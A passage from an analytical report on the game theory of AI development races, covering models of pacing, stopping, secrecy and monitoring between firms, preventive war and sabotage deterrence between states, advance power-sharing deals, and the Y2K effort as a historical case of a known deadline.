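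The difference is only about 1.5%. If the rival paced after drawing level, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370. So a leader that can see at once what its rival does should try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will then pace is above roughly 17%. Racing remains an equilibrium in this example because each firm is nearly certain that the other will race.

That is encouraging, but the pacing equilibrium requires a large concession from the leader, which must wait while the firm behind races to catch up. Two companies might accept that. A government that regards its lead as vital to national security probably wouldn't, and would want the follower to slow down as well. The follower has no reason to offer this, since it gains by catching up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how this can go wrong in a case it calls "Subversion", where a front-runner that fears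 catastrophe rationally pauses, and a laggard that fears it less uses the pause to try to overtake.

The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing from a level start is possible exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. The agreement is then self-enforcing, provided that each firm can see what the other is doing. This result holds for a wide range of profit functions.

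### What a rival can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period *L* before deployment. A firm that secretly races during this period gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

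The cheat therefore keeps its lead until disaster strikes, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. Using the same values as before, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, their condition gives the longest delay at which pacing can still hold:

| Effective hazard | Longest delay, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any delay |

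When the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails even if the firms see everything. At 1.0 and above, secrecy doesn't matter, because a firm wouldn't gain by cheating even if nobody ever noticed. Between those values, whether cooperation is possible depends on how soon rivals can see each other's internal progress. At a hazard of 0.7, for example, pacing works with a delay of 0.19 but not with one of 0.21.

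A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track its unreleased models. If a rival would otherwise race out of suspicion, showing it that there is nothing to fear is worth more to the firm than secrecy. Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

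The model probably understates the danger of secrecy. In it, a hidden system earns nothing and harms nobody until its owner releases it. A real developer could use a hidden system to speed up its own research, and so increase its lead faster than (1 − *g*)*L*. It could also lose control of the system before anyone outside knew it existed.

### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies are in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such a pause is so hard.

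In this second model, the firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both are known to be rational. The danger grows with capability, so once both firms reach a certain level, the stopping point, each would rather stop than go on alone. If one stops there, the other will too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so neither has to fear that stopping will leave it behind. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, development stops at or before this point.

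Reasoning backward from the last move protects cooperation here because the last firm still racing wants to stop. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the same reasoning leads players to defect from the start.

Perfect information and perfect trust limit the race, but the firms still go further than is good for them. In one of the paper's examples, profits again grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The firms stop when the hazard reaches α. If they decided jointly, they would stop at α − β, because they would count the damage that each does to the other. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 a year, the firms stop when the chance of disaster reaches about 39% a year, while a joint decision would stop them at about 22%.

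Now suppose each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing, so the risk continues. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If detection is faster, both firms always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, so they race past the stopping point. This overshoot gets shorter as detection improves.

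Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1, which means that racing for a year brings a 63% chance of disaster. In this case, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years. When the danger is that great, rational firms that trust each other to be rational hardly need monitoring.

### When a rival might never stop

Firms can't be sure their rivals are rational, however. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a chance that the other firm will never stop. They call this type of firm "crazy", but a developer that doesn't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

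Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date, without waiting to see whether the other really does. This works if each is confident enough that the other is rational, because otherwise it is tempting to race a little longer and wait for proof. Or one of them can stop first and count on the other to follow. With the values above, and the firms already past the stopping point, the chance that a rival is rational must be at least this high:

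| Average delay in learning that a rival has stopped | To stop together | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

As news gets faster, the two columns move in opposite directions. Stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But each firm also loses less by waiting for proof, which tempts it to let the other stop first and so undermines an agreement to stop together.

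In the row for two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the chance that a rival is rational is below 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race forever, as in the middle range of the first model. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as the chance that a rival is rational rises. When that chance is 50%, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%.

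More transparency can therefore hurt before it helps. If firms put the chance that a rival is rational at about 8%, they can stop together as long as news about a rival takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If the delay is a year, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. This happens only in a narrow band of low trust, so it is a poor argument for secrecy in general, but it suggests that limited monitoring could be worse than none between rivals that barely trust each other.

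These firms need little trust in each other because the danger is extreme. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, which still means a 45% chance of disaster a year, and the delay were two years, stopping together would require a 45% chance that the rival is rational, and stopping first would require 38%. The hopeful view has a strong point here, because evidence that convinces everyone of the danger raises both the hazard each firm believes in and the chance that its rival believes in it too.

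Assuming that stopping is permanent is a large simplification. A real developer could stop and later restart, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat of restarting could support either a longer race or an earlier stop. The result also changes if existing systems stay dangerous after development ends. In that case, only the risk added by one more step restrains the firms. A danger that is severe but no longer growing can't stop the race, and a higher level of background danger can prolong it because the firms have less to lose.

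### Does holding back mean that nobody builds it?

Researchers using simpler models, in which each side chooses once, disagree about which game this is. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that two countries have the same information and view of the risks. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first.

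Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that is worth more than the danger:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the shared cost *c* is larger, the two countries are in a coordination game. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is 30%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when *c* rises above 16. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger.

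The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion with much the same arithmetic. Winning is worth *W*, losing costs the same amount, and a disaster costs both sides *D*. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Building alone is then better than mutual restraint only if

(1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*, which means *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

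If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a coordination game whenever the chance of disaster is above 10%, and if disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, so the essay concludes that, by their own estimates, a deal with China should be possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

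The two models differ mainly in what they assume happens when both sides hold back. In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive, so restraint affects only who builds it and how carefully, whereas in the essay, nobody builds it.

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100 and disaster −900, with a 20% chance of disaster if anyone races. A side that races always beats one that doesn't. In the first row below, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back. In the second, somebody builds it anyway, and even careful development has a 15% chance of disaster.

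| If both hold back | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 |
| Somebody builds it carefully | −135 | −100 | −260 | −180 |

The first row is a coordination game, since racing alone is worse than holding back together. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the prize, the disaster and the danger of racing are the same in both rows. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, restraint lowers the risk of disaster only from 20% to 15%, which isn't worth the chance of losing the race. The coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster from careful development reaches about 11%. Abraham and colleagues' model assigns none of the shared cost to careful development, so *c* has to stand for the extra danger from haste. If careful development is nearly as dangerous as racing,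 *c* is small and the dilemma returns.

So two governments could agree on every number in the essay and still race, if both thought someone was bound to build superintelligence eventually. Or they might disagree about *W*. One reader of the essay objected that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% before the game changes.

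### Adding a date to the models

None of these models includes an announced arrival date. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh describe competition with no set end. The essay models a single choice, with no passage of time. Abraham and colleagues come closer in a second version of their model, where AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, but they leave for future work the case where that chance changes over time.

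If developers and governments were told that superintelligence would arrive on a fixed date whatever developers did, they would learn that restraint can't prevent it, which is RAND's assumption. That would move them from the first row of the table to the second, and could turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma even if they learned nothing new about the danger. The dilemma would arise only if careful development stayed risky. If there were enough time to make it reasonably safe, the second row would also be a coordination game. An effort-dependent date wouldn't move them to the second row, because superintelligence might still not be built for as long as everyone held back.

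In RAND's second version, countries also earn something in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose each country chooses one pace and sticks to it, and racing alone is worth 16 in the round when AGI arrives, at a shared cost of 10. Both will choose the careful pace only if it earns enough more than racing alone in every round without AGI. The difference has to be at least 0.67 if the chance of arrival is 10% a round, 6 if it is 50%, and 24 if it is 80%. News that arrival is likely soon therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, and news that it is unlikely for years makes it easier.

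An exact date would set the chance of AGI arriving to zero in every round but the last. If countries in the model could change pace each round, they would then have no reason to race early for the sake of AGI, since a country's chance of being first depends only on what it does in the round when AGI arrives. This result is an artefact of the model, because real developers accumulate chips, data and research, which carry an early lead over to the final day.

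*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does let leads build up. Suppose that competition in that model ended on a date both firms knew, with each keeping what it had gained and facing no risk afterwards. If a leader races too late for its rival to respond before that date, it adds (1 − *g*)α to its profit growth but exposes itself to the hazard. With the earlier values, the increase is 1.0. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worthwhile, so if there is any delay in observing a rival's actions, both firms race through the last stretch. Pacing then unravels from there back to the start, as cooperation does in other games with a known end. At a hazard of 1.2, racing isn't worthwhile, and pacing survives.

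Pacing also survives at a hazard of 0.7 if the firms can see each other's progress instantly, because a firm that breaks away is immediately in a mutual race. Its profits then grow at 0.3 (1.0 less the hazard of 0.7), compared with 0.5 from pacing. A known end would therefore make it far more valuable to observe a rival's internal progress quickly. In the middle range, even a short delay that was harmless while the end was unknown would be enough to start the unravelling.

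A prize for whoever was ahead on the date would be harder to resist. If two tied firms had paced until the final moment, either could win it by speeding up for an instant, at almost no extra risk, so even a hazard of 1.2 wouldn't keep them pacing to the end. They would need an agreement to share the prize, or one that ignored small leads.

When the date depends on effort, there is still a final stretch in which a party that cheats can finish before anyone reacts. It begins when a certain amount of work remains, rather than on a set date. If that work takes three months at full speed, it takes six at half speed. Slowing down allows more time for safety work, but it also lengthens the final stretch, so monitoring has to stay reliable for longer.

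A credible date would also settle whether anyone can build superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that moderate uncertainty about this makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. When the uncertainty is low, a confident front-runner and a desperate laggard are both more inclined to race. But the same term in the model also represents luck in who wins, and a date might remove only the doubt about feasibility.

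*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a model with a calendar. Two countries pause development and monitor each other, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The later a country secretly breaks the pause, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at first, but only 5.74 months after two years of pausing. The other side has to notice and respond within that time. In month 18.9 of the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter a breach costs more than the countries gain from the deal.

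If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries couldn't sustain a pause even at the start. Joint safety research that each side can verify would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5. All of these are much shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, proposed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario, so they are weak evidence of how long a real pause could last. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

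Gan calculates separately for each review date whether a pause can hold. The model therefore doesn't cover what two countries would do in month 12 if both had calculated that their agreement would fail in month 18.9. Because both would know when it would end, each would have a reason to break it first. The time to respond runs out because of growth in chips, so the countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance to limit that growth.

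## Would governments make a deal or strike first if they saw the date coming?

In the models discussed so far, a country that fears losing the race can only speed up or slow down. A real government could also use force to stop its rival. Political scientists have long studied when a state attacks a rival that is about to overtake it, and their reasoning also applies to a rival building superintelligence.

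### Why bargains fail

War is hard to explain if governments are rational. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.5 from a war and the weaker one 0.1. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.9. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops states from finding such a split, and concluded that there are two main causes.

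The first is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused, largely because its leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew how good its army had become, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

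The second cause is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the reason to break it. This can happen even when the two states agree completely about each other's strength and aims. If one of them is about to become much stronger, it can't bind itself not to use that strength, so the other may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

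Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a dispute over a prize that can't be divided is also a commitment problem, rather than a third cause of war. Being first to superintelligence is such a prize, because two countries can't both be first. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds they would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the draw could go to war anyway.

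A known date would ease the problem of private information. If one government expects superintelligence in two years and the other in thirty, they will disagree about what a delay is worth, and a government that warns of an early date may be bluffing. A date that both accept would resolve both problems, but it would not show who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government could still expect to win.

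A known date could make the commitment problem worse. In Fearon's model, preventive war, or war to stop a rival from growing stronger, happens partly because the two states agree about how power is shifting. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's causes of war to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more serious.

### A deal that certainty destroys

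Suppose states A and B share something worth 1 in each of two periods. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today. If B has superintelligence by the second period, A's chance falls to 10%. They can fight only once. The winner keeps everything that remains, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. In each period B proposes a split, and A can accept it or fight.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A. To prevent that, the most B can give A in the first period is all of it, worth 1. In the second period, if B doesn't have superintelligence, A could still get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from a war, so B has to leave it 0.5. If B does have superintelligence, a war would be worth less than nothing to A, and B can keep everything. If *p* is the chance that B gets superintelligence, A accepts a deal only when

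1 + 0.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 1.2, which means *p* ≤ 60%

The last row of the table instead assumes that one of the two states is certain to get superintelligence, and that A would have a 90% chance of winning a later war if A got it.

| What both states know about the second period | Most that peace can give A | What A gets by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B won't have superintelligence | 1.50 | 1.20 | Deal |
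| B has an even chance of having it | 1.25 | 1.20 | Deal |
| B will have it | 1.00 | 1.20 | War |
| Either A or B will have it, with even odds | 1.35 | 1.20 | Deal |

Suppose the two states are in the second row, and a perfectly reliable forecaster then announces whether B will succeed. They make a deal if the answer is no, which happens half the time, and go to war if it is yes. The forecast doesn't benefit A, because B never offers A more than it needs to, which is 1.2 in every case. B's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because a war is worth only 0.4 to it.

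In the last row, both states know exactly when superintelligence will arrive, but not which of them will be the winner. A deal is still possible unless B's chance of being the winner rises above about 71%, so in this example knowing the date does not by itself prevent a deal.

The example depends on B making the offers. If A could make them in the second period, a B with superintelligence would accept 0.7, the same amount it could get by fighting, which would leave 0.3 for A. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to A, and a deal could survive even if B were certain to succeed. But if fighting cost each side less than 0.15, certainty would lead to war no matter who made the offers. Powell's general rule is that war is unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus left after each side gets what it could get by fighting.

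A would also keep the peace if war were more destructive. If war did more than 0.4 of damage to each side, A would accept even certain decline. But deterring A takes more damage when the future at stake is longer. In Fearon's version, the second period lasts forever. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the whole future is worth 10. A can then expect 7 from a war, before subtracting the damage, and 1 from giving in, so only damage to A of more than 6 would deter it.

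Powell's main historical case shows how learning more can bring war closer. In 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was unsure whether Hitler intended to expand further east. Because of this uncertainty, Britain and France postponed war by making larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it stopped trying to avoid war. Similarly, a government may keep negotiating while it is unsure whether AI will let a rival dominate it, and stop once it is sure that AI will.

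### What the rising side can offer

In the example, B also wants to avoid a war. It could promise to leave A 0.5 in the second period even if it gets superintelligence. If B is certain to get superintelligence, A should accept when it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B will keep its word. If B has only an 80% chance of getting it, a 25% chance that B will keep its word is enough.

Patell and Guest (2026) find the same pattern in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. First, a penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little to a country that dominated all the others. Second, the leaders who make the promise may be gone by then, or may want different things once they have the power to take them. American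 voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

Patell and Guest conclude that a US promise of restraint is hard to believe when everyone is certain that the United States alone will achieve dominance. A credible promise is more feasible if rivals doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that it would want to use it. The promise also has to last only until the rivals expect to catch up. A known date might remove some of the doubt that makes a weak promise good enough.

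The promise may have to cover companies too. Patell and Guest cite a study that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company announced a date, the Chinese government might well treat it as the US government's date.

B could also slow down. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't give up some of their future power, as states sometimes do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. In the example, B gets 0.8 if its chance of superintelligence is 60% or less, and 0.4 if the chance is higher, so B should keep its chance at or below 60% if A can see what it is doing. B can do this only if the date depends on effort. If the date is fixed, B can't offer to delay, and peace depends on its promises.

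The example leaves out the wealth that superintelligence might create, which would give B more to lose by slowing down. B could in principle use that wealth to offer A a generous settlement, but the commitment problem would remain, because once B no longer had to fear A, it would have no more reason to share the new wealth than to share what the two have now.

### How likely is a strike?

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless commercial research.

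Two of these reasons depend on leaders not taking superintelligence seriously, and a credible date would change that. The United States accepted some danger of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Governments' complacency may therefore be helping to keep the peace between them, even though it also leads them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

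Much depends on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. Fearon doubts it, arguing in a 2025 essay, according to Rendall and colleagues, that an opponent could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the example, A accepts a deal even when B is certain to get superintelligence, provided that A's chance of winning a later war stays at 40% or more. Nuclear weapons that B couldn't neutralise would have a similar effect by making any later war too destructive for B. But even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

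A known date can reduce the pressure to strike early. If A's chance of winning stays at 70% until B has superintelligence, A can keep negotiating until shortly before the date without weakening its position. If the date is unknown, every month of talks carries a risk of waiting too long. With a known date, the danger would be concentrated in the last few months, when promises are also hardest to sustain.

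### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Sabotage might give governments a less drastic option than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that aggressively tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, and knows that the others know it, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are in this situation by default, because they consider AI projects relatively easy to disrupt.

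A's choice depends heavily on how easy sabotage is. In the example, suppose A would lose 0.1 by trying to set back B's project, and B would not retaliate. If B is otherwise certain to succeed, sabotage is at least as good for A as war when it works 60% of the time or more. If it works less often, A is back to choosing between war and decline.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or believable enough to deter anyone. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, objects that the proposal doesn't set a clear limit for projects, or one that others could monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack and that the victim may be unable to retaliate, so the proposal lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence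 work. The title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a related worry, that governments can't respond to progress they can't see.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that this kind of deterrence would slow every side down, but warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

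Knowing when a particular project would succeed would partly answer the objection that the lines are unclear, because its rivals would know when they had to act. But it would also give them a deadline for attacking, and Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a state may be tempted to act before its opportunity disappears. Deterrence is most stable when a state that sees something alarming has time to wait and ask questions.

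### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the danger of a strike is a reason to cooperate. It examines the view that the United States must race because the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This view also assumes that governments understand what superintelligence would do and care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it.

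According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, its rivals don't understand what is coming, but then they aren't racing and the United States has no need to. In the second, the United States keeps its project secret, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity involved. In the third, its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, which would mean the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. A known date would rule out the first situation.

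China would keep up if it could steal the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's. Gaining such an advantage would probably require progress too fast for safety research to keep up with. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country.

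Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a coordination game. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Another example in the same paper suggests that the odds would have to be much better. In it, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control of its own. It therefore sees a 10% chance of ruin if it builds and a 20% chance if it holds back, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China was doing the same. A government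 that reasoned this way would accept a one-in-nine chance that its rival was holding back only if it thought that building superintelligence was about 89% likely to end in ruin.

Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strong for leaders who think racing would probably destroy them, and weak for those who think they can manage the risk. Knowing the date would not show which group is right. Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make it easier to inspect without exposing other secrets. That distinction looks doubtful now that the companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public.

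### Dealing before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is in doubt, because a country that already has superintelligence has no reason to sign one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it.

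Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which, without a deal, one country ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so at even odds it would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Satisfying both countries takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, and the remaining 98% is the gain from a deal.

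The gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer which country would win, as the table shows. The table also gives a second figure, which extends Forethought's example to deals that might not hold. For that figure, I assume that the deal gives each country 5,000 units, and that a country whose partner breaks it ends up with 1 unit.

| Chance that the US would win | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources | Confidence the US needs that an even split will hold | Confidence China needs |
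|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 54% | 54% |
| 80% | 84% | 87% | 22% |
| 90% | 60% | 97% | 11% |
| 95% | 37% | It would refuse | 5% |
| 99% | 9% | It would refuse | 1% |

A front-runner with a 90% chance of winning would still accept an even split, but only if it was almost sure that the split would hold. If its chance of winning was above about 92%, it would want more than half, however strong the guarantees were.

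Forethought also shows that both sides should expect the gain from a deal to fall if they wait, whatever the odds are now. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move that to 70% or 90%. The gain would then be 94% or 60% of all resources, an average of 77%, compared with 84% today. The leader has some reason to wait, because its position without a deal improves on average. But the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both would still do better than if they waited.

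These gains depend on how governments value resources. If they valued every unit equally, each would want a guaranteed 5,000 units to give up an even chance of winning, and the deal would gain them nothing. A government that cared mainly about finishing ahead of its rivals might prefer the gamble. But the example leaves out wars and disasters, and avoiding those would make a deal more valuable.

The hardest part is enforcement, since the winner will be able to ignore the deal. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to abandon the deal and each can retaliate against small breaches. They could also have AI systems enforce the deal, even against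 the country that built them, or jointly build a force to police it. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but says that a country might build up the crucial technology in secret, and that leaders might find such untested arrangements too strange to rely on.

Forethought also worries that people would sign away the future before they understood it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. As safeguards, Forethought proposes testing whether the parties understand a deal, capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made. These safeguards suit private contracts better than treaties, because no court could cancel an agreement between two superpowers. But a cap could work for both, and would also leave the winner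 with less to gain by cheating.

### Is it better to negotiate early or late?

Governments may benefit from waiting to negotiate because they will know more. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence today may take it seriously once they have seen what slightly weaker systems can do, and AI itself may provide better ways to monitor an agreement. But an early start may also help, because the parties have less to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clear who stands to gain power from AI, those people will do more to protect their advantage.

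The two sides are partly talking about different agreements. A deal to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win, so it should come early. A deal to pause at a dangerous level of capability requires evidence about where that level is, so its details may have to come late. Governments could first agree on how to share power and conduct inspections, then set the danger threshold later.

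Forethought considers a similar compromise, in which the first agreement is temporary and the parties promise to renegotiate near its end. Governments that are unsure what they are giving up would then commit to less. But whichever side is stronger when they renegotiate will get better terms. A known expiry date, like a known last round, may therefore lead both sides to race as it approaches, and the original deal may collapse.

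Conditions for a deal would be best if governments knew that superintelligence was a few years away but had no idea who would build it. They would have a reason to negotiate and no lead to protect. That situation may not last long, because the best evidence about the date tends to come from the developer that is furthest ahead. The METR estimate that shortened many forecasts in November, for example, measured how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. A government that waits for such evidence before negotiating may learn the date and the likely winner at the same time.

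## What have rivals done when a date was known in advance?

No two rivals have both known in advance when one of them would finish a decisive technology, so there is no direct historical test of a known arrival date. Rivals have known many other dates in advance, such as when a treaty would lapse, a ban would start or their computers would fail. In four of these cases, the records are good enough to count what the rivals did.

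### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 their programs would read the year as "00" and go wrong. Everyone knew the date, and it couldn't be moved. Nobody could gain by reaching it first, and the damage could spread from one country to another.

Governments organised late for Y2K. The World Bank began an outreach programme in 1997, and officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999, less than eleven months before the deadline. According to its final report (2000), it held 45 regional conferences and sent a bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, so that each country could use what the others had learned. It did no repairs itself. During the date change, 159 countries reported their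 status. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* explains the plan: New Zealand would be the first industrialised country to enter the new year, and any failures there would give countries in later time zones some hours to react.

No country suffered serious disruption. The centre thinks countries cooperated because the problem threatened all of them, with an "unmovable deadline", and because a country that had fixed its own systems could still be hurt by a neighbour that hadn't. The centre was reporting on its own success, but the explanation is plausible. Cooperation was also easier than in either of the games this report began with, because a bank that repaired its computers was better off whatever other banks did, so it didn't need to trust them first. Helping others was also cheap. Rich countries gave poorer ones a little over $100 million and the World Bank lent $169 million,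 compared with the estimated $200 billion that companies spent on the problem.

If anything, there was an incentive to start late. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, better tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters also didn't have to test equipment that others had already tested, and they seem to have done no worse. Critics concluded that the early starters had wasted money. The centre replied that those countries depended more on computers and couldn't safely wait. Either way, it is hard to tell how much cooperation contributed to the good outcome.

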